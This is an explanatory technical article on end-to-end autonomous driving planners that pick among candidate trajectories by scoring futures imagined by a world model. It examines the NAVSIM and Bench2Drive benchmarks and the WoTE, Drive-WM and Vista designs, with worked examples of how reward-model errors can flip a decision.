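# World models and reward models in end-to-end driving: planning by imagined trajectories and the risks of an unvalidated scorer

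## Driving planners, world models and reward models

An automated car's planner decides where the car will go, usually by producing a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions and headings for about the next four seconds. It produces a new one several times a second. Some recent research planners propose many trajectories at once. A world model, a learned predictor of how the scene will change, forecasts what would follow from each trajectory, and a reward model, a learned grader, scores each forecast. The car then drives the trajectory with the highest score. The score's reliability as a sign of safe driving depends on what the reward model learned from. In most published systems it learned from a simulator's rules, and few researchers have checked its scores against what happens to cars on the road.

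### From copying a driver to choosing among candidates

Engineers traditionally build automated driving systems as a chain of modules that detect objects, predict their motion, plan, and control the steering and pedals. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problems with this design to the connections between modules. A detector can improve by its own metric without helping the planner, and a predictor can produce futures that the planner cannot use. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one learned system that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls and is trained as a whole. Some early systems had no recognisable internal structure, but many current ones do, commonly a bird's-eye view (BEV), which represents the scene as seen from above. Guan and colleagues still count these as end-to-end because training for the final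 driving task also shapes the inner representations.

Imitation learning is the most common way to train an end-to-end driving system. Researchers record human drivers and train the network to produce trajectories close to theirs. The recordings mostly show situations that competent drivers get into, so a network that drifts slightly off course soon faces scenes unlike its training data, makes larger errors there, and drifts further.

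Imitation also struggles when a scene allows more than one good manoeuvre. When a delivery van blocks half the lane and a car is approaching from the other side, a good driver may pass the van at once, if the gap allows it, or wait behind it until the car has passed. A navigation command such as "left" or "straight" does not distinguish between these plans, since both go straight on. If a network is trained on many such scenes to output a single trajectory at the smallest average distance from the human ones, its best answer lies between the two, half out of the lane and half stopped, which could be dangerous. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of such a network as an average of distinct intents, feasible but uninformative.

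The usual remedy is to have the planner propose several trajectories and pick one. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) sorts planners by where these candidates come from. Some planners keep a large fixed vocabulary, typically 8,192 four-second trajectories, and score every entry in every scene. Such a vocabulary is built by clustering recorded driving; *FlowR2A* started from 700,000 trajectories in nuPlan, a large public dataset of human driving with its own simulator. Other planners start with a smaller set of typical trajectories, called anchors, and adjust each one to fit the scene. The planners compared in the paper use from 20 to 8,192 candidates, and in every case the resulting drive depends on the step that picks one.

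### The decision rule

Write *s* for the current scene, as the system represents it, and τ (tau) for one candidate trajectory of the ego vehicle, the vehicle that the planner drives. The world model *W* takes both and returns an imagined future, *W*(*s*, τ). The reward model *R* takes that imagined future together with the trajectory and returns a number. From the set of candidates $\mathcal{T}$ the planner chooses

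$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} R\big(W(s,\tau),\,\tau\big).$$

In the van example, *W* might return a map for the overtaking trajectory in which the ego vehicle and the oncoming car nearly touch after two seconds, and a map for the waiting trajectory with a clear gap throughout. *R* scores the waiting trajectory higher, so the ego vehicle waits. Each forecast is conditional on the ego vehicle driving the given trajectory τ, and includes how the oncoming driver would respond.

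Several strong planners score trajectories without *W*, using only the current scene and the trajectory itself. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, argue that it is hard to grade a candidate without knowing the future it leads to. Their planner, WoTE, follows the rule above almost exactly.

The idea of a world model is older than its use in driving planners. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, trace much of the current interest to work by Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed that an artificial agent could learn a compact representation of its environment and use it for planning. The future that a world model imagines can take the form of video, a map from above, or an array of internal features that people cannot read.

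Choosing among imagined futures at driving time is different from training a policy inside a world model, although papers use the same vocabulary for both. A policy is a network that outputs the action directly. During training inside a world model, it drives through imagined scenes, a reward model or a formula grades the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour whatever scored well. The trained policy can then drive without *W* or *R*. Under the decision rule, the weights stay fixed on the road, and the car's computer runs *W* and *R* on every candidate at every planning step, so both have to be fast. An error in *R* at driving time can promote a bad candidate in scenes where there is one to choose, while an error during training can teach the policy to make the same mistake repeatedly.

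In a third approach, DriveFuture, by Hong and colleagues, feeds the world model's predicted future into the network that generates the trajectory, as an additional input. The forecast therefore influences the plan without any ranking of finished plans.

### Reward functions and reward models

A reward function is a fixed formula that takes a map and the positions of all road users over four seconds, checks for collisions, wheels off the road and so on, and computes a number. A benchmark can supply these inputs because its recordings come with labelled objects, a map and the next few seconds of traffic. A moving car has only its own perception's estimate of the present. Older planners applied rules to that estimate anyway, but Li, Wang and colleagues object that such rules inherit perception errors and may not allow end-to-end training.

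A reward model is a network that learns to predict the reward function's score from sensor features. Commonly, a simulator executes a candidate trajectory in a recorded scene, the reward function scores the outcome, and the network is trained to match that score. Li, Liu and colleagues label all 8,192 trajectories in their vocabulary this way for every training scene. The car can then use the network to score a trajectory without needing the true positions of anything in the scene.

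A high predicted score can therefore mislead because the network predicts the formula's score inaccurately or because the formula's score doesn't reflect how good the driving is. More simulator labels can reduce the first error but not the second, since the labels come from the formula.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test evaluates the plan a planner produces from one recorded moment, without executing the plan. In a closed-loop test, the planner acts, observes the resulting situation and plans again until the drive ends.

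The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned trajectory and the one the human drove. If the human waited behind a van, a plan that safely overtakes it scores poorly because it ends up many metres away, while a plan half a metre off the human's path may clip the van and still score well. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems with nuScenes, a dataset on which many planners competed. About 75 per cent of its scenarios are trivial straight driving, and a network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on it.

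Closed-loop tests reveal compounding errors that open-loop tests miss. They are most realistic on real roads, but Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that road tests are costly, risky and impossible to repeat exactly. Tests in simulators are repeatable, but the simulated images and traffic differ from real ones.

### NAVSIM and its driving score

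NAVSIM, a benchmark by Dauner and colleagues, is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real camera and LiDAR data from a recorded moment, along with the car's speed, acceleration and a command (left, straight or right). It returns a four-second trajectory and gets no further information. A simulated controller then steers a simplified model of the car along that trajectory, at ten steps a second, on a map seen from above. All other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, which is called non-reactive simulation. The metrics resemble those of a closed-loop simulator, but the test is open loop because the planner gets no feedback from the simulation. NAVSIM results are nevertheless often labelled "closed-loop metrics", as in *FlowR2A*.

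The PDM Score (PDMS) combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1. It is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner.

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the ego vehicle hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist through its own fault, and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a fraction of an estimated safe maximum.
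- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the ego vehicle, carrying on at its present speed and heading, would collide within a set threshold of time.
- C, comfort, compares acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with fixed limits.

The formula is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

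A plan with EP of 0.8 and everything else at 1 scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If the ego vehicle causes a collision with another vehicle, NC is 0 and so is the score. If it hits a bollard instead, the score halves to 0.458. A near miss without a collision that sets TTC to 0 reduces the original score to 0.5. Papers usually multiply by 100, so 0.917 appears as 91.7.

The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8 on NAVSIM's test set. Almost all of the points they lose are for progress, where they average 87.5. Progress is measured against an estimated safe maximum, which comes from a rule-based planner that knows the true position of everything and drives faster than the humans. A planner can therefore outscore the humans by covering more ground, without otherwise driving better. The human score is also high partly because of how the scenes were selected. Dauner and colleagues discarded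 every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, to remove label errors and scenes without an acceptable solution. They also discarded every scene in which holding speed and heading constant scored above 0.8, to remove trivial scenes. About 103,000 training samples (navtrain) and 12,000 test samples (navtest) remain.

Dauner and colleagues tested whether PDMS correlates with closed-loop driving performance by running 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. For every type of planner, PDMS tracked the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own distance-based open-loop score did. This is fair support for replacing displacement error with the PDMS formula. The result does not cover perception, because nuPlan simulates no cameras and the planners received the true positions of other road users. Dauner and colleagues add that a high PDMS does not always imply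 a high closed-loop score, and a planner trained against the formula can learn to neglect what it leaves out.

### What the second version adds

Cao and colleagues changed both the score and the test. The extended score, EPDMS, multiplies in two more conditions, driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC). In the weighted average, lane keeping (LK) and two comfort terms replace the old comfort term. History comfort (HC) takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort (EC) compares successive plans, so that a planner which keeps changing its mind loses points:

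$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{LK} + 2\,\mathrm{HC} + 2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}.$$

Each term weighs less in the longer list, so a near miss now removes 5/16 of the score, down from 5/12. A filter also ignores a planner's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues concede that it can also hide real failures, because human driving is an imperfect standard.

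The new two-stage test is meant to show whether a planner can recover from its own small errors. Before any planner is tested, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would have seen from other positions. These positions surround the point the human driver had reached four seconds later, spaced every half metre up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road. In stage 1, the planner plans from the real images. In stage 2, it plans from each rendered viewpoint, about a dozen per scene in the study that validated the method. Other vehicles now follow a simple car-following rule and react to the ego vehicle, but pedestrians still replay their recorded motion.

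The final score multiplies the stage 1 score by a weighted average of the stage 2 scores:

$$S = E_1 \sum_j w_j\,E_{2,j}, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_j$ is the distance between the end of the first plan and the start of follow-up *j*, and the weights add up to 1. The released code sets σ² to 0.1 square metres, as *CodeWAM* (2026) records, so only very close follow-ups matter. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 metres from one follow-up and 0.4 metres from another. The weights are then 0.68 and 0.32. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer start and crashes from the farther one, the total is 0.9 × (0.68 × 0.9), or 0.55.

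Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variance in nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 70 per cent for the best single-stage test. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the two-stage score correlates with the performance of real vehicles.

EPDMS scores can differ greatly depending on the test. The official two-stage test uses navhard, a small set of difficult scenes. Many papers instead compute EPDMS in a single stage on the older navtest scenes, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. Hong and colleagues report an EPDMS of 89.9 for DriveFuture on navtest and 55.5 on navhard.

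### Bench2Drive

Dauner and colleagues themselves urge developers to use a closed-loop simulator alongside NAVSIM. A common choice for end-to-end planners is *Bench2Drive*, which Jia, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 because most such planners had been tested only on replayed logs. It runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders streets with computer graphics. The planner drives 220 routes, five for each of 44 kinds of interactive situation, and traffic responds to the planner's actions.

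Each Bench2Drive route is about 150 metres long and, as *iPad* (2025) notes, contains one safety-critical event. An older CARLA test used routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, which planners could hardly finish without an error. *AdaWM* (2025) argues that short routes allow a finer assessment of separate skills. Bench2Drive reports success rates for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

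Bench2Drive's two main metrics are the Success Rate, the share of routes that the planner completes in time and without an infraction, and the Driving Score, which multiplies the completed share of a route by penalties for infractions. Planners that learn by imitation on this benchmark copy demonstrations from another driving program, Think2Drive. Bench2Drive provides the feedback that NAVSIM lacks, but its images are simulated, while NAVSIM's are real.

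### One recorded future, hundreds of candidates

In the van example, the recording shows that the human driver waited while the oncoming car went by. A planner with 256 candidates has to score pulling out early, pulling out late, creeping forward, and many variants of each. For nearly all of them the log contains no outcome, so it doesn't show, for example, whether the oncoming driver would have braked. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty of simulation from recorded data, because someone has to decide how the surrounding vehicles respond when the automated car departs from the log. Li, Wang and colleagues meet the same difficulty in training a world model, which must predict a different future for every candidate when the dataset contains only one.

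Simulators have to assume how the oncoming car would react if the ego vehicle pulled out from behind the van. In the first version of NAVSIM, the oncoming car keeps to its recorded path and speed even if the ego vehicle is in the way. In the second, it brakes according to a formula. A reward model trained on either version also learns that version's assumption. The log can't be used to correct it, because the human driver stayed behind the van and the oncoming car never had to react.

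## How one planner imagines and scores 256 trajectories

WoTE, the planner by Li and colleagues, has few parts and public code, which makes it easy to trace one decision from the sensors to the chosen trajectory. It proposes 256 trajectories, imagines the future that would follow each one, and predicts six rewards from that future. Five of these rewards are predictions of subscores from NAVSIM, which is also the main test on which Li and colleagues report results.

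### From sensors to candidates

WoTE takes in a camera picture and a LiDAR scan. The picture joins the front view to cropped front-left and front-right views, at 256 by 1,024 pixels, and the scan covers a 64-by-64-metre square around the ego vehicle. An encoder from TransFuser, an older imitation-learning planner, fuses the two into a BEV state, which is a grid of 8 by 8 cells with a list of numbers (features) in each. If the grid spans the same square as the scan, each cell is about 8 metres wide, longer than most cars, though its features can still encode where in the cell a car stands. Because the grid is so coarse, the world model can process hundreds of copies of it quickly.

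The 256 candidates start out as anchors. Before training, Li and colleagues run K-means clustering on all the human trajectories in the training set. This algorithm sorts the trajectories into 256 groups of similar ones and returns the average of each group. A refinement step then adjusts each anchor to the scene. A small network, the trajectory encoder TE, turns an anchor τ into a vector. An attention layer uses that vector to draw relevant information from the BEV state *B*, and a second small network (an MLP) outputs an offset, which WoTE adds to the anchor:

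$$\hat\tau = \tau + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{CrossAttention}(\mathrm{TE}(\tau),\,B,\,B)\big).$$

In the van example, an anchor that swings out by a typical two metres might become one that clears this particular van.

In each scene, training moves only the anchor closest to the human's path towards that path. Where the human waited behind the van, training improves a waiting anchor, while the overtaking anchors improve in scenes where the human overtook. This keeps the candidates diverse, but the refinement loss doesn't measure how the other 255 trajectories would turn out in a given scene, so WoTE relies on its scorer to reject the bad ones.

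### Two imagined moments for each candidate

The trajectory encoder turns each refined trajectory into a vector called the action embedding. The world model, a two-layer transformer, takes this embedding and the 64 cells of the BEV state as input, for a total of 65 vectors. It outputs 64 vectors that describe the scene two seconds later and an updated action embedding. WoTE feeds this output through the same network again to predict the scene at four seconds. The graphics processor does this for all 256 trajectories in parallel, so a single decision involves 512 predicted BEV states.

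Li and colleagues chose BEV features over video mainly for speed. Many driving world models generate images by diffusion, which refines each image over many passes through a network, while WoTE needs one pass for each predicted moment.

WoTE represents each imagined future as two snapshots. A collision one second into the plan happens before either snapshot, so the reward model has to infer it from the scenes before and after it and from the action embedding. When Li and colleagues removed the middle snapshot and had the world model jump straight from the present to four seconds, PDMS fell from 85.6 to 84.0.

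The reward model stacks the current BEV state and the two predicted ones, passes them through convolution layers, and averages the result over the whole grid. It joins this average to the action embeddings and outputs six rewards. The imitation reward is high for a trajectory close to what a human driver would do. The other five, the simulation rewards, predict NC, DAC, TTC, comfort and EP, the components of PDMS.

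### Where the training labels come from

Each training scene has only one recorded future, so Li and colleagues use nuPlan's traffic simulator to produce a future map and a set of rule-based scores for each of the 256 anchors. In their released code, a script computes these scores before training and stores them in a file. Navtrain has about 103,000 training samples, which gives about 26 million pairs of scene and anchor.

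Li and colleagues explain in their supplement that the simulator drives each anchor with the same type of controller and simplified car model as NAVSIM's test, starting from the car's real speed and acceleration. If the anchor includes a turn that the car is going too fast to make, the simulated car runs wide, and the rules score the path it took.

The future maps are the world model's training labels. During training, a decoder turns each predicted BEV state into a map with seven classes, including road, walkway, vehicle and pedestrian, and the loss compares this map with the simulator's map for that anchor. *ProDrive* (2026), a planner with a similar world model, makes such labels by drawing the ego vehicle's box on the future map at the position the candidate would have reached. If WoTE's maps are based on replayed traffic, as NAVSIM's scores are, the 256 maps for a scene differ only in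 the ego vehicle's position, and the world model cannot learn from them how traffic responds to the ego vehicle.

The scores also reflect the rules' exceptions. *NAVSIM* does not count a collision against the ego vehicle if it is stationary, because replayed traffic cannot brake or swerve. A trajectory that pulls out from behind the van and stops in the oncoming lane can therefore keep an NC label of 1 even if the replayed car drives into the ego vehicle. Its progress label would be lower, but the reward model would not learn from this example that the manoeuvre leads to a crash.

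The imitation label comes from the recording. If $d_i$ is the distance between anchor *i* and the human trajectory, the label is

$$r^{*}_{\mathrm{im},i} = \frac{\exp(-d_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(-d_j)}.$$

The labels of all *N* = 256 anchors add up to 1, so they average about 0.004, and even a good candidate's label may be only a few hundredths.

Li and colleagues train all the parts together on the sum of four losses, which cover the maps, the simulation rewards, the imitation reward and the refined trajectory. Training takes about three hours on eight graphics processors. To save time, the scorer trains on the fixed anchors, whose labels are already in the file, although it scores refined trajectories when driving. ProDrive instead saves time by giving each proposal the stored simulator scores of the nearest anchor, though those scores may be wrong for the proposal itself.

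WoTE's reward model therefore learns to predict nearly the same subscores that NAVSIM later uses to test the planner. The test is still meaningful because WoTE has to predict the subscores from sensor data in scenes it did not train on. But a high PDMS is mainly evidence that WoTE predicts NAVSIM's rules well, and weaker evidence of how well it drives in situations those rules misjudge. Before NAVSIM existed, the rule-based Predictive Driver Model similarly used the scoring function to choose among its own proposals, with the true positions of other road users as input.

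### Combining six rewards into one total

WoTE combines the six predictions in one formula:

$$r_{\mathrm{final}} = w_1\log r_{\mathrm{im}} + w_2\log r_{\mathrm{NC}} + w_3\log r_{\mathrm{DAC}} + w_4\log\big(5\,r_{\mathrm{TTC}} + 2\,r_{\mathrm{C}} + 5\,r_{\mathrm{EP}}\big),$$

with $w_1 = 0.1$, $w_2 = w_3 = 0.5$ and $w_4 = 1.0$. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the whole expression, which makes it a cost, lowest for the best trajectory. Since WoTE picks the highest total, the sign has to go before maximising.

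Taking the exponential of both sides leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the formula easier to compare with PDMS:

$$e^{r_{\mathrm{final}}} = r_{\mathrm{im}}^{0.1}\,\sqrt{r_{\mathrm{NC}}\,r_{\mathrm{DAC}}}\;\big(5\,r_{\mathrm{TTC}} + 2\,r_{\mathrm{C}} + 5\,r_{\mathrm{EP}}\big).$$

The bracket is the weighted sum from PDMS, but the two penalties are now under a square root. A predicted NC of 0.8 would therefore cut this product by only about 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for PDMS. PDMS has no imitation factor. If the network predicted its imitation label exactly, the imitation term would fall by 0.1 for every unit of distance from the human trajectory, so it works as a mild penalty for unusual driving.

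Suppose that trajectory A stays behind the van and trajectory B overtakes it. The reward model predicts the following for each:

| Predicted reward | A (wait) | B (overtake) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NC | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| DAC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| TTC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| EP | 0.60 | 0.95 |

An NC of 0.80 means roughly a one-in-five chance of an at-fault collision with another road user. For A, the bracket is 4.75 + 2 + 3 = 9.75, and with natural logarithms the total is

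$$0.1\ln 0.02 + 0.5\ln 0.99 + 0.5\ln 0.98 + \ln 9.75 = 1.871.$$

For B, the bracket is 4.25 + 2 + 4.75 = 11, and the total is

$$0.1\ln 0.01 + 0.5\ln 0.80 + 0.5\ln 0.98 + \ln 11 = 1.816.$$

A scores higher, so the ego vehicle waits. Suppose the reward model overestimates B's NC and predicts 0.95, with everything else unchanged. B's total rises to 1.902, and the ego vehicle pulls out. B outscores A once its predicted NC exceeds about 0.89, so an error of less than 0.1 in one of the twelve numbers is enough to reverse the decision.

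The imitation term also determines which trajectory is chosen in this example. Without it, A totals 2.262 and B 2.276, so the ego vehicle would overtake even though the reward model correctly predicted the one-in-five collision risk. With the same predictions, the PDMS formula scores A higher, at 0.79 to 0.72. The rankings differ because the square root shrinks the penalty for collision risk enough that B's extra progress outweighs it.

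### Results on NAVSIM

Li and colleagues' main results table gives WoTE a PDMS of 88.3 on NAVSIM's test set. TransFuser, which outputs a single trajectory from the same sensors, scores 84.0, and Hydra-MDP, which evaluates 8,192 candidates without imagining futures, reaches 86.5. The paper's text gives WoTE 87.1, probably left over from an earlier result, since another version of the paper has that figure in its results table. The released model scores 88.3. In *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) retrained WoTE with a larger set of anchors and also measured 88.3 with 256 candidates. They were comparing it with a rival planner of their own, so they had no reason to inflate its score.

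Li and colleagues tested which parts of WoTE produce the gain by training reduced versions for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 50, so all of these scores are lower. TransFuser alone scored 81.0. Adding 256 candidates and a reward model that used only the present BEV state raised the score to 83.2, and adding the imagined futures to the reward model's input raised it to 85.6. The imagined futures account for about half of the total gain in this experiment, and they improved the collision subscore (NC) from 97.1 to 98.0.

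### Imitation rewards against simulation rewards

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward by changing their weights at driving time. WoTE selects the candidate it predicts to be most human-like when only the imitation reward is on, and selects by predicted NAVSIM subscores when only the simulation rewards are on. The supplement adds versions with other imitation weights. All five rows below come from models trained for 20 epochs.

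| Rewards used for selection | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| Simulation only | 96.5 | 94.7 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Both, imitation weight 0.01 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 85.4 |
| Both, imitation weight 0.1 (default) | 98.0 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Both, imitation weight 1 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |

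Selecting trajectories by the simulation rewards alone gives a PDMS of 83.6, about the same as the 83.5 from the imitation reward alone. With the simulation rewards, the car stays on the road more often and covers more ground, but it causes more collisions and near misses. Over the 12,146 test scenes, the difference in the NC subscore amounts to about 170 more scenes with a collision, if all of these involve other road users, and the difference in the TTC subscore to about 400 more with a near miss. But the car leaves the drivable area in about 270 fewer scenes. These differences roughly cancel in PDMS because hitting a pedestrian and putting a wheel over the kerb both reduce a scene's score to zero.

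Oddly, the scorer trained on collision labels chose more trajectories that led to collisions than the one trained to recognise human-like driving. The simulation rewards alone gave almost the same NC and TTC as TransFuser, which does not choose among candidates and scored 96.4 and 90.3 in the same set of experiments. Picking the best of 256 trajectories by predicted simulation rewards therefore had almost no benefit for collisions and near misses.

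The square root in the formula may be part of the reason, since it keeps the penalty for predicted collisions small, as in the van example. But when Li and colleagues gave NC ten times the weight and left the imitation reward at its default, NC rose only from 98.0 to 98.2. If underweighting were the main problem, one would expect a larger improvement. More likely, the reward model overestimates NC for some dangerous candidates, and picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to select them. The imitation reward removes many of those candidates because few human drivers would drive that way.

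The row with an imitation weight of 0.01 fits this explanation. At that weight, the imitation term barely distinguishes between plausible candidates and mostly penalizes those whose predicted imitation reward is close to zero. It still recovers most of the performance lost when the simulation rewards are used alone, bringing NC back to 97.7 and PDMS to 85.4. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that the two kinds of reward are complementary, but they did not examine which candidates the imitation reward rules out.

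The WoTE paper describes its planner as robust to the choice of weights because, apart from the imitation weight of 1, every variation tested kept PDMS between 85.2 and 85.7. But settings with the same PDMS can differ in safety. A tenfold weight on NC and a tenfold weight on the bracket that contains progress both give a PDMS of 85.7, but NC is 98.2 and TTC is 93.8 with the first, compared with 97.7 and 92.3 with the second. The second setting offsets its worse collision and near-miss scores with better progress, so a developer who tunes the weights by PDMS alone would have no reason to prefer the safer setting.

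### More candidates, and the time they take

More candidates give the planner more good options, but also more chances to choose a bad one with an inflated score. In WoTE, the benefit outweighs the risk up to 256 candidates, though with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues trained and tested versions with 64, 128 and 256 candidates, which scored 84.5, 85.4 and 85.6.

Li and colleagues then gave the scorer, which was trained on 256 anchors, a new set of 1,024 without refining them. PDMS was 85.3, compared with 84.0 for the original 256 anchors, also unrefined. They take this as a sign that the scorer generalises well to unseen trajectories. The result does show that the scorer has done more than memorise how good each of its 256 anchors tends to be. But the new anchors come from the same dataset of human driving, so the experiment doesn't test how the scorer would handle trajectories that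 no human would drive.

Wang and colleagues trained WoTE on 1,024 anchors and drew 256, 512 or all 1,024 of them at test time. PDMS rose slightly, from 88.3 to 88.4 to 88.7. NC stayed between 98.3 and 98.4, so using more anchors within this range had little effect on collisions.

WoTE takes 18.7 milliseconds per decision with 256 candidates and 17.2 with 64 on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre graphics card. Both times are well under the 100 milliseconds available to a planner making ten decisions a second, although computers in cars are usually weaker than data-centre hardware. On an RTX 3090, a desktop card, Wang and colleagues measured 37.0 milliseconds for 256 candidates and 49.2 for 1,024. They note that WoTE's computation grows with the number of candidates times the number of predicted steps, because it predicts a separate future for each candidate. Memory use also grows, and training with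 1,024 anchors took 33.9 gigabytes.

### WoTE in a closed-loop simulator

For their test on Bench2Drive, Li and colleagues added candidate trajectories, the world model and the reward model to TCP, an existing imitation-learning planner. This version selects a trajectory using only the imitation reward, NC and DAC. It leaves out near misses, comfort and progress, so the experiment does not test the formula used on NAVSIM in closed loop.

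The Driving Score rose from TCP's 59.90 to 61.71, and the Success Rate from 30.00 to 31.36 per cent. The planner succeeded on 69 of the 220 routes, compared with TCP's 66, and failed on the other 151. Li and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, and a difference of three routes could easily be chance. The improvement is consistent with the NAVSIM scores, but it is much weaker evidence.

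## Other ways to imagine a future and to score it

WoTE predicts the future as a coarse grid of features and learns to score it from NAVSIM's rules. Other systems generate video of the road ahead, and their scores come from object detectors, the world model's uncertainty, or staged crashes in a computer-graphics simulator. Video takes so long to generate that several newer designs use the world model and the reward model only to train the planner, not to drive the car.

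### Scoring generated video with detectors

Wang, He and colleagues (*Driving into the Future*, 2023) describe Drive-WM as the first system to use a driving world model for end-to-end planning. For each candidate trajectory, it generates video for all six camera views in the nuScenes dataset. They chose video because it can show hazards that a map of boxes and lines leaves out, such as a damaged road surface or water from a sprinkler.

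The six views have to match where they overlap, or a car on the border between two of them might appear in only one. Drive-WM first generates three views that do not overlap, then fills in the three between them, each from its two neighbours. This raised a measure of consistency between neighbouring views from 46 to 94 per cent of its value on real images.

Drive-WM extends a planning tree one step at a time. The following example shows one step as the ego vehicle closes in on a slower car in its lane.

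1. VAD, an existing end-to-end planner, takes the current camera images and proposes three trajectories, one for each of the commands "go straight", "turn left" and "turn right". Here, they keep the lane, move into the left lane and drift towards the kerb.
2. The world model receives each trajectory as a series of small displacements and generates a video to match. In the lane-keeping video, the car ahead gets closer.
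3. An object detector and a map predictor process the generated images as if they came from real cameras. They return the positions of other road users, the kerb and the centre line of the lane.
4. A fixed formula turns these positions into two rewards. The object reward depends on the distance to other road users, and the map reward on staying clear of the kerb and close to the centre line. Drive-WM multiplies the two and picks the trajectory with the highest product.

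Suppose the lane-keeping trajectory gets a map reward of 0.9 and an object reward of 0.2, so its score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If moving left scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and drifting right scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the ego vehicle moves left. The tree then advances to the next moment, and VAD proposes three more trajectories. The search continues only from the highest-scoring branch, so it can miss a manoeuvre that scores slightly worse now but much better two seconds later.

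The scorer in Drive-WM is a reward function rather than a reward model, since nobody trained it to predict a score. But its inputs come from networks that were trained on real images and are applied here to generated ones. Wang, He and colleagues tested how well this works by specifying where the world model should draw objects and then running a detector on the generated images. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 20.7, compared with 37.8 on real images. For the map predictor, the figures were 37.7 and 59.3. Some generated cars are therefore in the wrong place or look too unlike cars to be detected, and the object reward does not account for cars the detector misses.

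The planning test used recorded nuScenes scenes, with the three trajectories as candidates. With the correct command, VAD's plans were on average 0.72 metres from the human path and had a collision rate of 0.22 per cent. With a random command, these figures rose to 1.02 metres and 0.93 per cent. Choosing a trajectory by its imagined future reduced them to 0.80 metres and 0.26 per cent. The rewards therefore carry useful information, but they mostly recover the navigation command, which a car following a route already has. Most nuScenes scenes are also straight driving, so a planner that always went straight might do nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

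Wang, He and colleagues also tried a scorer that needs no list of hazards. They showed generated videos of a road with puddles to GPT-4V, a general-purpose vision and language model, and asked it to rate possible manoeuvres. The model rated steering round the water positively and driving through it at speed negatively. They presented this only as an example and did not measure how often such ratings are right.

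### The world model's own uncertainty as a reward

Drive-WM's detectors were trained on a single dataset, which *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes as a likely bottleneck in unfamiliar places. The paper's world model, also called Vista, was trained on about 1,735 hours of YouTube driving video and on nuScenes. It predicts 2.5 seconds of front-camera video at a time and can compute a reward without detectors or labels.

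Diffusion models start each video from random noise and gradually remove it, so different noise gives a different video. If many drivers in the training data did the same thing in similar scenes, the videos should resemble each other. Unusual actions tend to produce more varied results. Vista predicts the outcome of an action *a* from the same camera image *c* several times, *M* in all, and measures the disagreement:

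$$R(c,a)=\exp\left[\operatorname{avg}\left(-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(D^{(m)}(c,a)-\mu'\big)^2\right)\right].$$

$D^{(m)}$ is the *m*-th prediction, an array of numbers that encodes the video in compressed form, and μ′ is the mean of the *M* predictions. The sum gives a variance for each number in the array, and "avg" averages these variances over the whole clip. If all the predictions are identical, the reward is 1. An average variance of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90, and 0.3 gives 0.74.

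Gao and colleagues write that they designed the reward to satisfy the axioms of probability, since it always lies between 0 and 1. That doesn't make it the probability of any event, so a reward of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive. The reward is higher for actions whose outcomes the model can predict consistently. In recordings of competent drivers, these will mostly be ordinary, safe actions, so the reward works a little like WoTE's imitation reward. But swerving around a ladder on the motorway is rare in the data, so it could score poorly even when it is the right thing to do. A dangerous action would score well if the model consistently predicted a harmless outcome, which is a concern because Vista has trouble predicting crashes.

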